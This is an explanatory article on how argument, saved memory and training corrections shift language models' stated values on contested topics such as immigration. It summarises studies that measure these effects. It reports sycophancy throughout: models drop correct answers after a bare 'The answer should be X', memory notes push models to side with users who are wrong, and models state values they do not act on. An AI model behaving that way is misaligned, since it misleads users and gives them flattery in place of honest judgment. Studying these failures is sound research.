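# How human correction and guided dialogue shape a language model's stated values, and what happens when few people do the correcting

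## What a model's stated values are and how people can change them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting which words should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. People ask chatbots for facts and for help with letters or code, but also for judgments, such as whether the death penalty is just or how many immigrants a country should admit. Developers shape these judgments partly by collecting corrections and ratings from other people. Users can also shift them just by objecting.

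Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" It replies that immigration brings a country workers and new businesses, and that closing the gates would be a mistake. The person objects that the schools and clinics in their town are full, and the chatbot now answers that a pause would be reasonable. Who else gets the revised answer depends on where the objection is kept. If it is only in this conversation, the next person to ask will get the original reply. If the service has stored a note about this user's opinions, the revised answer may return next week, but only for this user. If the company later trains on the exchange, the objection becomes one of a great many messages that shape the next version's answers to everyone.

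### Stated values, stances and actions

A value-laden prompt calls for a judgment about what ought to happen. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the question about closing the gates as an example. "What is the current immigration rate?" is a factual query instead. A model's stated value is the position it expresses in answer to a value-laden prompt, even if it acts differently in practice. A stance is one answer's position on a topic, which can be support, neutral or oppose. The stance is toward the topic, whichever way the question is put, so "Yes, we should stop all immigration" opposes immigration even though it agrees with the questioner.

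Bhatia and colleagues treat values as latent positions that a model's stances reveal. "Stated value" refers only to what a model writes, whether or not anything stable lies behind it, and not to what the model does. For example, a model may say it values fairness when asked, yet screen job applications unfairly. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) calls this mismatch the value–action gap.

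### What sits behind an answer

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text the model uses to produce an answer, including the conversation so far, is its context. The numbers inside the model that turn a context into probabilities are its weights, and every user of a given version shares them. A user who types an objection into a chat changes the context but not the weights.

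Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of text. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) points out that a pretrained model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people would prefer. Training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

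Bowman also warns that the values a model expresses need not match those of its creators or of the web text it learned from. One unwanted result is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a person only to please them. The chatbot's second answer on immigration might be sycophantic, or it might be a fair response to a consideration that the first answer missed. We cannot tell which from the exchange alone.

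Developers usually want RLHF to move a model only so far from where it started, and for that they need a measure of distance. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives one for two distributions P and Q over the same words:

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as P puts weight on words that Q makes unlikely. A common form of RLHF subtracts a multiple of this number from the reward to penalize the model for drifting from what it was before RLHF.

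### Five routes of influence

People can change what a model says by giving feedback that developers use to alter its weights, or through argument and saved memory, which work through its context. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found developers training on comparisons between outputs, scores, written comments, edits, example answers written by people, and cues inferred from ordinary conversation.

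| Route | What the person supplies | What changes | Who is affected | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument within a conversation | An objection, a reason, a counterexample | The context | That person | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the context |
| Saved memory | Personal details or standing instructions that the service stores | The context of later conversations | That person | Until someone edits or deletes the note |
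| Written examples | Answers for the model to imitate, or edits of its own answers | The weights, through SFT | Everyone who uses the trained version | Until later training overrides it or a new model takes over |
| Follow-up messages used for training | Complaints, rewordings and thanks from ordinary chats | The weights, by whichever method the developer picks | Everyone who uses the trained version | As for written examples |
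| Ratings | A choice between answers, or a score | The weights, through RLHF or DPO | Everyone who uses the trained version | As for written examples |

One message can affect a model by two of these routes. The complaint about full clinics immediately affects the conversation in which it appears, and if the developer keeps it for training, it may also change the weights months later.

The two context routes need no training. In the experiments of *Echoes of Agreement* (2025), models shifted their stance when a user supplied arguments for or against a claim, both in single questions and over several turns. The evidence on stored information about a user is more mixed. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different inferred politics. When those politics were held in memory, every answer about immigration and national identity still mentioned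 cultural diversity and economic growth, but the answers differed in how they handled demographic change. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect by placing short user biographies before survey questions. When the biography described the user as liberal or conservative, every model with enough usable answers moved towards that side. Race, gender, age and education mattered much less. However, a biography placed before a question is only a crude substitute for a real memory feature.

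Bhatia and colleagues found that, among the training methods that change a model's weights, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) largely determines its stated values, at least with the datasets developers commonly use.

### Measuring a stated value

To say that a correction changed a model's stated value, one needs a number before and a number after. A single answer will not do, because the program draws words at random and may produce a different stance the next time. Bhatia and colleagues therefore define a model's value on a topic as an average over many questions and many answers. With n questions and m answers to each, the estimate is:

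$$V_s(T)=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p(s\mid x_i,\,y_{ij},\,T)$$

Here T is the topic, s is one of the three stances (support, neutral or oppose), xᵢ is the i-th question on the topic, and yᵢⱼ is the model's j-th answer to that question. The term after the summation signs is the probability that yᵢⱼ takes stance s. The formula's values for the three stances sum to one.

The researchers used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, drawn from prompts that people across 75 countries had written. The model under test wrote five answers to each question. A second model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as support, neutral or oppose, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each label. They averaged these probabilities over the five answers and then over the questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

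An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take three questions on immigration. For the first, about admitting more refugees, suppose the five answers receive support probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.60. Doing the same for the other labels and questions gives:

| Question | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the country admit more refugees? | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
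| Should firms be free to hire from abroad? | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Should we close the gates and stop immigration? | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Average: the model's stated value on immigration | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Suppose developers train the model on corrections that favour immigration, and the averages become 0.55 for support, 0.35 for neutral and 0.10 for oppose. The changes are +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. Bhatia and colleagues call each such difference a drift magnitude, and a change like this between two points in training is value drift. The KL divergence of the new averages from the old, using natural logarithms, is about 0.14. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) computed KL divergences between different countries' answers to the World Values Survey, and got 0.07 for the United States and Britain and 0.44 for Germany and Iran. Those figures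 come from different questions with more answer options, so they give only a very rough sense of scale.

The average hides differences between questions. The model in the example leans towards support on refugees and towards opposition on closing the gates, but a model with 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20 on every question would get the same score. "Neutral" also covers both balanced answers and refusals to answer. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral items from one training dataset and found that 62% were refusals. A model that moves from neutral to support may therefore have changed its position, or it may only have started answering.

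### Why survey answers can mislead

Many studies use an easier method, giving the model a questionnaire written for humans and having it pick an option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice with the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, each with four levels of agreement and no neutral choice. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice. Without such prompts, several models never picked a permitted option. Röttger and colleagues read a sample of the non-compliant answers and found that 63% argued both sides. Forcing a choice discards these two-sided answers and records a side the model would not otherwise have taken.

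The side a model took also depended on trivial wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts" but disagreed when prompted for its "view". It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. When Röttger and colleagues asked for free text, such as a blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing, which suggests that the multiple-choice format had pushed answers towards "agree".

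These are old models, and newer ones are less sensitive to wording, though it still affects their answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues wrote pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed which side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and in 4.2% for three closed ones. Some of these reversals may be legitimate, since the two phrases carry different assumptions. Letting models answer in free text doesn't solve the problem, because loaded premises strongly shifted those answers too.

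How a model is asked to answer also affects what it says. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models a US census survey and found that they tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A". When the options were shuffled, the answers were close to random. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, had models rate possible responses to a situation one at a time, choose between them in pairs, and then write their own. In one case GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, gave its highest rating to one response, picked another in the paired comparisons, and wrote about a third concern in its own response. Across models, the ranking of values from ratings correlated at 0.73 with the ranking from paired choices, but at only 0.43 with the ranking from written responses.

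*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) measures response bias using pairs of items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Someone who scores 4 out of 5 on both has shown only a tendency to agree. Half the difference between the two scores estimates the trait (here 0), and their average minus the midpoint of 3 estimates the bias (here 1 point). On a 300-item personality test, this kind of bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between 56 models, against 9–16% between people. It was weaker in the most capable models but still present. Because the test covered personality, the percentages may not carry over to political or moral questions, but any questionnaire whose items all point one way cannot separate the trait from the bias.

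Even the way the program picks words affects the values a model states. Libovický compared a Mistral model's survey answers with those of Americans. When he sampled words at random, as chatbots normally do, the gap was about as small as the gap between Western countries. When he always took the most probable word, using the same model and prompt, the gap was nearly three times as large as the one between Germans and Iranians.

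Stated values do have some stability. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, using counterarguments, reversed questions and other languages. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found that framing could shift scores on cultural values by more than a fifth of the scale, but the ranking of 20 models stayed much the same. Part of that stability may be spurious, because the study kept the answer options in a fixed order, and a model that tends to choose the second option will do so under every framing. Still, a comparison under identical conditions is safer than any single score. A before-and-after test of a correction should keep the questions, format and sampling method fixed, and the change it finds should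 be larger than rewording the questions would produce.

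## What correction does within a conversation

When the user in the immigration example objects that the town's clinics are full, the objection joins the context, and the model computes its next answer from the longer text. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write this as a move from one probability distribution to another:

$$p(y\mid x,\varnothing)\;\rightarrow\;p(y\mid x,c)$$

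Here x is the question, y is the answer, ∅ is an empty context and c is whatever text has built up before the model answers the question again. Since a model writes one word at a time, the distribution on the right is a product:

$$p(y\mid x,c)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,c,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The symbol θ stands for the weights, which stay fixed throughout. The objection is part of c, the text that each next word depends on, so it can affect every word of the new answer. The model's own words also become part of that text, so once a reply has begun with "You're right", it is less likely to go on to defend the original answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, read conversations in which models gave way to a user. The models bent or dropped their original reasoning to fit what the user had said, and seldom apologised.

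### How far argument moves a model

*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) was an early test of how often one model could talk another out of its decision in 100 morally ambiguous scenarios. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, the most easily persuaded of the eight models, changed their decisions in almost half of the scenarios. When Llama 3.1 70B argued with Claude 3 Haiku, the probability of choosing a given action moved by 0.49 on average in ambiguous scenarios but by only 0.06 in clear-cut ones. Extending the conversation from two turns to ten added little. All of these models are now long out of date.

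Geng and colleagues tested newer models, on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. They generated the dilemmas from principles in Michael Sandel's book *Justice*. The safety queries were requests that one model would answer and another would refuse. Each model first chose between a statement supporting a position and one opposing it. It then talked with a model from another family for up to ten rounds, and afterwards answered the same question again. In the debate condition, each model defended an assigned side by whatever means it liked. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to win the other over with one of five techniques from research on political persuasion:

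- information, meaning relevant facts
- values, meaning an argument that the position fits what the listener already cares about
- norms, meaning what most people think or would disapprove of
- empathy, meaning the point of view of those affected
- elite cues, meaning endorsements from high-status members of a group.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's choice changed.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
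|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7 | 24.9 | 24.4 | 44.4 |
| Information | 72.7 | 27.2 | 24.4 | 37.8 |
| Values | 60.8 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 41.7 |
| Norms | 62.9 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 41.1 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 29.3 | 24.4 | 38.3 |
| Elite cues | 64.4 | 15.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 |

Results varied much more between models than between techniques. Facts moved GPT-5 most, but telling it what respected people think moved it nearly as much. For DeepSeek V3.1, these endorsements worked slightly better than facts. A model that responded mainly to reasons would be moved much more by facts than by endorsements.

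Models also rated their agreement from 0 to 100. After debate, GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points away from the side it started on, and Claude 4 Sonnet moved 19.1 points. These changes were more than small shifts across the midpoint.

The researchers tested behaviour as well as stated opinions. For instance, a model that had discussed veganism might have to pick a restaurant, and a separate model judged which position the choice implied. After debate, the implied position had changed in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5 and 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude's behaviour changed more often than its stated opinions did. The persuasion technique made no detectable difference to behaviour. When the researchers varied the length of the conversation from two rounds to ten, stated beliefs shifted early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing. A user who stops arguing once the model has agreed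 may therefore see only part of the effect.

A model's stated views can shift even when nobody argues with it. In another part of the study, models read long political texts and then answered 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed its answer on 27.2% of them, Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%, generally towards the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues then blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic and found no consistent drop in the shifts. The overall slant of a text seems to matter at least as much as its claims about the topic.

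The persuaders behind these percentages were models, not people, and they were instructed to keep pressing for up to ten rounds. Models already disagreed on the safety queries, where a "changed belief" can mean that a model started or stopped refusing a request. Claude's figures are low partly because it often refused these queries and then tended to convince its partner that they were harmful. The study shows that conversation alone can reverse a model's position, but not how often an ordinary user's objection does so.

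### Which side prevails over ten turns

In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) followed models turn by turn through ten scenarios, which can show changes that tests before and after a conversation miss. Each scenario involved a conflict between two defensible values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Five set self-direction against security, such as when someone's independence clashes with social expectations. The other five set universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power (getting ahead oneself).

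The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and another model played the user. In some conversations the researchers told neither side to favour a value, and in others they told only the user. In the rest, they also steered the assistant towards the user's value or the opposite one. They did this with written instructions, with instructions plus reminders whenever the assistant strayed, or by adjusting the numbers inside the assistant as it wrote, at a fixed or varying strength.

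To track the assistant's leaning, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly a text expresses each value. Subtracting the standardised score for one value from the score for its rival gives the model's relative alignment at turn t, written Aₜ. Two numbers then summarise a conversation of T turns:

$$TE=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t \qquad\qquad ND=A_T-A_1$$

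The temporal effect (TE) is the average score over the whole conversation, and the net drift (ND) is the change in score from the first turn to the last. Suppose the scores over five turns are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, where positive numbers favour self-direction and negative numbers favour security. Someone promoting self-direction could read the temporal effect of +0.24 as a mild success, even though the net drift is −1.4 and the conversation ends favouring security.

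When neither the user nor the assistant pushed for a value, the models on the whole leaned towards universalism and self-direction. When only the user pushed, the assistant tended to follow. A user arguing for power could shift the average to favour power, but a user arguing for security could not overcome the models' stronger leaning towards self-direction. When the user and assistant pushed for opposing values, the one that matched the model's baseline leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons, and it made little difference which of them pushed for it.

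Early gains often faded. In one set of conversations, both the user and the assistant's written instructions pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power. Its replies moved that way for three or four turns, then shifted back, and favoured universalism by the seventh. In another set, Qwen had instructions to promote self-direction while the user argued for security. Its score started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The average still favoured self-direction, almost entirely because of the opening reply. The user's pressure explains at most part of the fall, since Qwen's score also dropped by 0.87 in the same scenarios without that pressure. Adjusting the model's internal numbers often held the intended direction better than written instructions, but in some directions it badly damaged the writing. Llama 3.1 8B got stuck repeating itself, and its coherence score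 fell from about 93 out of 100 to below 30.

Liscio and colleagues used a probe to measure the model's internal activity rather than the values it stated. The probe's accuracy is moderate, and nobody checked its readings of these conversations against human judgments. The assistants were also small by current standards, and real users may be more persuasive or less consistent than the simulated one.

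One experiment found frequent reversals, and the other found that the baseline leaning was hard to overcome. Both results make sense if pressure moves a model from wherever it starts, because a push can then reverse a weak leaning but only soften a strong one. Geng and colleagues also chose safety queries on which models disagree, and they explicitly tasked the persuaders with changing the other model's mind. The practical lesson for someone correcting a model is to check its position again several turns after it agrees.

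### When a changed answer is reasonable

A model that never changed its answer would be useless to argue with. If a user points out that clinics are full, the model has a reason to give a more cautious second answer on immigration. If the user had written only "That's wrong" and received the same second answer, the change would look like sycophancy. The two cases differ in what caused the change, and most moral questions have no answer key to show whether the change was justified.

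Changing one feature of a prompt at a time can help show which features affect a model's answer. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each dispute in 11 ways that kept the central conflict the same, then asked four models who was at fault. Removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since each model gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of the original disputes when asked repeatedly. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, although it added no moral facts.

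Short persuasive additions changed 10.8% of verdicts, and some of these changes are easier to defend than others. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator's conduct. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, because the model has no information about those people or what they heard. Yet statements that others blamed the narrator had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" tended to backfire. When a man who had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea added that sentence, three of the four models changed their verdict from nobody at fault to him at fault. He had given no new facts, so his tone changed the verdicts, though the models did not simply favor the narrator. These additions were part of the first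 message, so they show what sways a judgment in general, not how a model handles an objection to an answer it has already given.

Models changed their verdicts most often when the case was least clear. Across all the rewrites, they abandoned 54.0% of their "no one at fault" verdicts but only 8.9% of those blaming the other party. Being easily moved on a close question is not a fault in itself, but it means that irrelevant details can change the verdict as well as relevant ones.

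Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, studied what makes models yield. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale, then varied three things.

The first was how far the argument's conclusion lay from the model's own view. Models closed 30–50% of the gap when it was one or two points, but only 7–24% when it was four or more. Weaker arguments for distant positions do not seem to explain this, because the pattern barely changed after adjusting for a judge's ratings of the arguments' persuasiveness and clarity, among other things. Some caution towards distant views is sensible, since they conflict with more of what one already believes. But a model that discounts distant views will also discount correct criticism when its own view is badly wrong.

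Wang and Koch next planted a position in the prompt and varied whom they attributed it to. GPT-4o adopted the position 91% of the time when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's. Most of the effect came from the word "your". The effect was much weaker in newer models but still present. When Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original view, seven of the eight models still kept the planted position they had adopted in 26–47% of cases. The eighth, Qwen 2.5, kept it in 86%.

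Finally, they put the model in a group with three others. When all three disagreed with them, the less capable models gave up their original answer in 91.5% of cases and the more capable ones in 41.5%. Some of the stronger models were most confident when one of the others agreed with them and two disagreed.

Wang and Koch point out that closeness, ownership and numbers are not in themselves evidence about what is right. They also object to counting every change of mind as a failure, because a model can yield for good reasons. Standing firm is not always a success either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model by rewarding it for arguing well. It became more decisive, and the order of the options stopped affecting its choices, but it remained prone to sycophancy and sensitive to reframing.

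### Does a good argument do more than a bare objection?

This question suggests a practical test. Take a value question the model has already answered, and continue the conversation in four separate copies. In the first, ask the question again with no objection. In the second, object without giving a reason. In the third, give a good argument for the opposing view, and in the fourth a bad argument of the same length and tone. Repeat this over many questions and record how often the stance changes. Two differences then matter most:

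$$\text{effect of objecting}=P(\text{change}\mid\text{bare objection})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{question repeated})$$

$$\text{effect of the reason}=P(\text{change}\mid\text{good argument})-P(\text{change}\mid\text{bare objection})$$

Suppose a model changes its stance in 10% of cases when asked again, 40% after a bare objection and 45% after a good argument. The objection accounts for 30 points and the reason for only 5, so most of the movement is sycophancy. A model with rates of 10%, 15% and 45% changes its stance just as often after a good argument, but mostly because of the reason given, which is a much better basis for changing. Testing a bad argument as well provides a comparison, because a model may respond to length or a confident tone instead of content.

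Kim and Khashabi came close to running this test, though on factual multiple-choice questions. They collected cases in which two models disagreed, then presented one model's answer to the other as a challenge from the user. When the first answer was wrong, the challenge was always right, so they could separate good changes from bad ones. These are averages over eight models:

| Challenge | Adopted the new answer | When the first answer was wrong | When the first answer was right |
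|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, with full reasoning | 56.1% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| Formal, with half the reasoning removed | 43.3% | 51.9% | 34.3% |
| Formal, with the answer only | 24.1% | 31.7% | 16.4% |
| "Are you sure?" plus a different answer | 53.8% | 64.5% | 42.5% |
| "The answer should be X" | 84.5% | 92.9% | 75.7% |

When challenged in a formal style, the models changed their answers 32 percentage points more often if given full reasoning than if given only an answer, and better reasoning was more likely to work. But the casual challenge "The answer should be X" changed their answers 28 points more often than the full argument did, and it made them abandon three quarters of their correct answers. Part of that gap may come from the instructions. The formal challenges included an instruction to weigh the new material against the model's own analysis, while the casual ones did not, and a model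 could read "The answer should be X" as an order.

The same experiment shows that a model's answer depends partly on who seems to be speaking. The model chose the challenger's answer 56.1% of the time when a user presented the reasoning as a rebuttal, but 43.6% of the time when the researchers placed the same reasoning side by side with the original answer and asked it to judge between them. Judging side by side also produced the best balance of good changes over bad. A user who wants a model's considered view could therefore open a new conversation and present both positions without saying which is theirs.

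Moving the test from facts to values brings two difficulties. First, a bare objection is sometimes a reason. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad and replies "Being near my parents matters more to me than that", they have supplied what the advice should depend on. The test works better for questions about what a country or everyone ought to do, where the model learns little from one person's disagreement. Second, someone has to decide which arguments are good. People on both sides of an issue could rate them without knowing how the models responded, and the test should push models in both political directions. Models' reactions could also be compared with people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' judgments of how far a single argument should shift a belief with how far people's beliefs actually shifted, and found only slight agreement. The gap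 varied with how the argument was written and which persuasion strategy it used, but not with the type of claim. But people also change their minds for poor reasons, so matching them would not prove that a model reasons well.

### What saved memory carries over

When a user argues a model into a different view, the change ordinarily ends with the conversation, unless the developer later trains on the exchange. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs right after each discussion, so their results do not show how quickly a shift fades once the conversation changes topic.

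A typical saved-memory system stores short notes from a conversation and adds some or all of them to the context of later ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which the service puts all its notes about a user before the new question. An objection to immigration that the user raised last month may then appear in the context of a new conversation as a fact about them.

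*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot as they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers condensed each history into a memory profile, then asked several models for advice about ten personal conflicts. All ten came from Reddit posts, and the forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

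Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT-4.1 Mini 73%. Adding the memory profile raised these rates by 45, 33 and 16 percentage points, while adding the full conversations instead raised them by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Memory profiles made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although full conversations did make Llama more agreeable. In the memory condition, the researchers also told the models to personalise their answers, which may explain part of the increase. Commercial memory features may also work differently. On political topics, the researchers tested full conversations but not memory profiles. The models' explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer those views.

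Condensing a conversation can make a model more likely to give up a correct answer for the user's, because of what the condensed version leaves out. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which a user defends a moral rule that would excuse a wrong action, using 200 cases on which human annotators had strongly agreed about the right choice. They later asked the model about the case and counted how often it abandoned a correct answer for the user's. With the whole earlier conversation in its context, GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time. With notes from commercial memory systems instead, the rates were 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. On science and medicine questions, the rate was no higher than 4% with any of the three systems.

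The main cause was the step that extracts the notes, which tended to record what the user believed and drop what the assistant had said in reply. With Mem0, the later rate of sycophancy was about the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had then admitted the mistake. Memory also helped when the user had been right and the model initially wrong, with the stored notes leading the model to the correct answer in 72–87% of the moral cases.

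In the worst version of this problem, which *OP-Bench* (2026) calls "value-level sycophancy", a model consistently takes the user's side in moral or social dilemmas, whatever the circumstances. How common this is in ordinary use remains unclear. Pulipaka and colleagues report a median failure rate of 97% across 18 models for sycophancy caused by memory, but they had searched for combinations of notes and questions that would trigger it. Their result shows that nearly all the models have the weakness, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter it.

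Bensal and colleagues also tried three remedies on Mem0, where the rate of sycophancy on moral questions was initially 41.0%. Warning the model that its notes might contain opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%. Feeding the assistant's replies into the extraction step lowered it to 20.3%, although the system often recorded those replies as the user's own beliefs. Replacing the notes with a summary that recorded who said what lowered it most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved the model's recall of facts about the user. But the summaries could not reconcile new statements with old ones, so a user who changed their mind over several months could leave the model with contradictory accounts of their beliefs.

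## How written corrections are trained into a model

Unlike a saved note, a correction that a developer trains on reaches everyone who uses the next version of the model, and those users cannot see who objected or why. Developers can train on example answers that people write for training, on edits and critiques of answers the model has given, or on users' replies to those answers.

Example answers enter the weights through supervised fine-tuning, the stage that, as Bhatia and colleagues found, largely determines a model's stated values. For a question x and an example answer of T words, training reduces a quantity called the loss:

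$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The lower the probability the model gives to each word in the example, the more that word adds to the loss. A word given a probability of 0.2 adds 1.61, and if training raises the probability to 0.5, it adds only 0.69. The formula treats every word alike, so it doesn't indicate whether the example is meant to teach an opinion, politeness or length. Which other questions the lesson affects depends on how the model generalises, and developers can find that out only by testing.

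### Example answers

In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison, in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, showed that 80 example answers were enough to change the values GPT-3 expressed. GPT-3 was then a purely pretrained model, and earlier studies had found negative associations with race, gender and religion in its output. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the method grew out of work for a customer who wanted respectful behaviour from the model. It has seven steps:

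1. Choose sensitive topics. The researchers settled on eight categories: violence and abuse, health, human characteristics and behaviour, injustice, political opinion, relationships, sexual activity and terrorism.
2. Write down the desired position on each. On politics, the model should stay nonpartisan unless someone is undermining human rights or the law. On human characteristics, it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards.
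3. Write questions. Seventy covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. Ten targeted categories where GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"
4. Write answers. A professional writer produced them, at 40 to 340 words each. The researchers supplied outlines for the ten targeted questions, and checked and modified the other answers to fit the positions.
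5. Fine-tune GPT-3 on the 80 pairs.
6. Test the new model on other questions and look for shortcomings.
7. Add examples that address the shortcomings, and repeat. Solaiman and Dennison did this once.

The finished dataset took up about 120 kilobytes, roughly one part in five million of the text GPT-3 had learned from.

For the final test, the researchers wrote five new questions in each category, all aimed at weaknesses, and had each model answer every question three times. This produced 120 answers per model size. Three people, who did not know which model had written each answer, scored it from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position. A separate program estimated how likely a reader would be to find each answer toxic. Since any well-written text might have improved GPT-3, the researchers also fine-tuned control models on 100 extracts from books and Wikipedia.

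The models trained on the 80 answers matched the desired positions significantly better in every category. Their answers were also less toxic. The control models' toxicity fell between that of these models and the original ones, so good prose explains only part of the improvement. The method worked best on the largest models. The biggest version of GPT-3 went from being the most toxic of all the sizes before training to the least toxic afterwards. On most tests of general ability, it stayed within one percentage point of its original score. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that as models grow, developers will need fewer examples to produce the same change.

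Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so the model had not simply memorised positions. The researchers guessed that the examples made it draw on similar text from pretraining. If so, they noted, the method could support nearly any position, because nearly any position appears somewhere in the pretraining data.

Training sometimes replaced old biases with new ones. When the largest model completed sentences about Muslims, its most common descriptive word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual". In sentences about Jewish people, "Intelligence", which is still a stereotype, replaced derogatory words and references to genocide. Some smaller models still associated Muslims with terrorism after training.

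The human scores measured agreement with positions that the researchers had written, so a high score shows that the model learned those positions, regardless of whether they were good ones. Solaiman and Dennison described their positions as reflecting "one cultural lens", shaped by US law and industry priorities, and warned that choosing positions for large groups could marginalise minorities. OpenAI left open who should be consulted in designing such a dataset, and who is accountable when a user receives an answer that conflicts with their own values. Both questions became more pressing because the experiment showed that a small amount of text can change a model's answers.

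### Edits and written critiques

A finished answer doesn't show a model what was wrong with earlier drafts. In *Second Thoughts are Best*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tried to teach this through edits. They took existing datasets that pair a social situation with two responses, one that breaks a moral norm and one that respects it. They gave insertions, deletions and replacements each a weight, and an algorithm found the chain of edits with the lowest total weight that turned the bad response into the good one. For example, it could turn "Keep the wallet" into "Return the wallet today" by replacing "Keep" with "Return" and inserting "today". Changing the weights produced several chains for the same pair.

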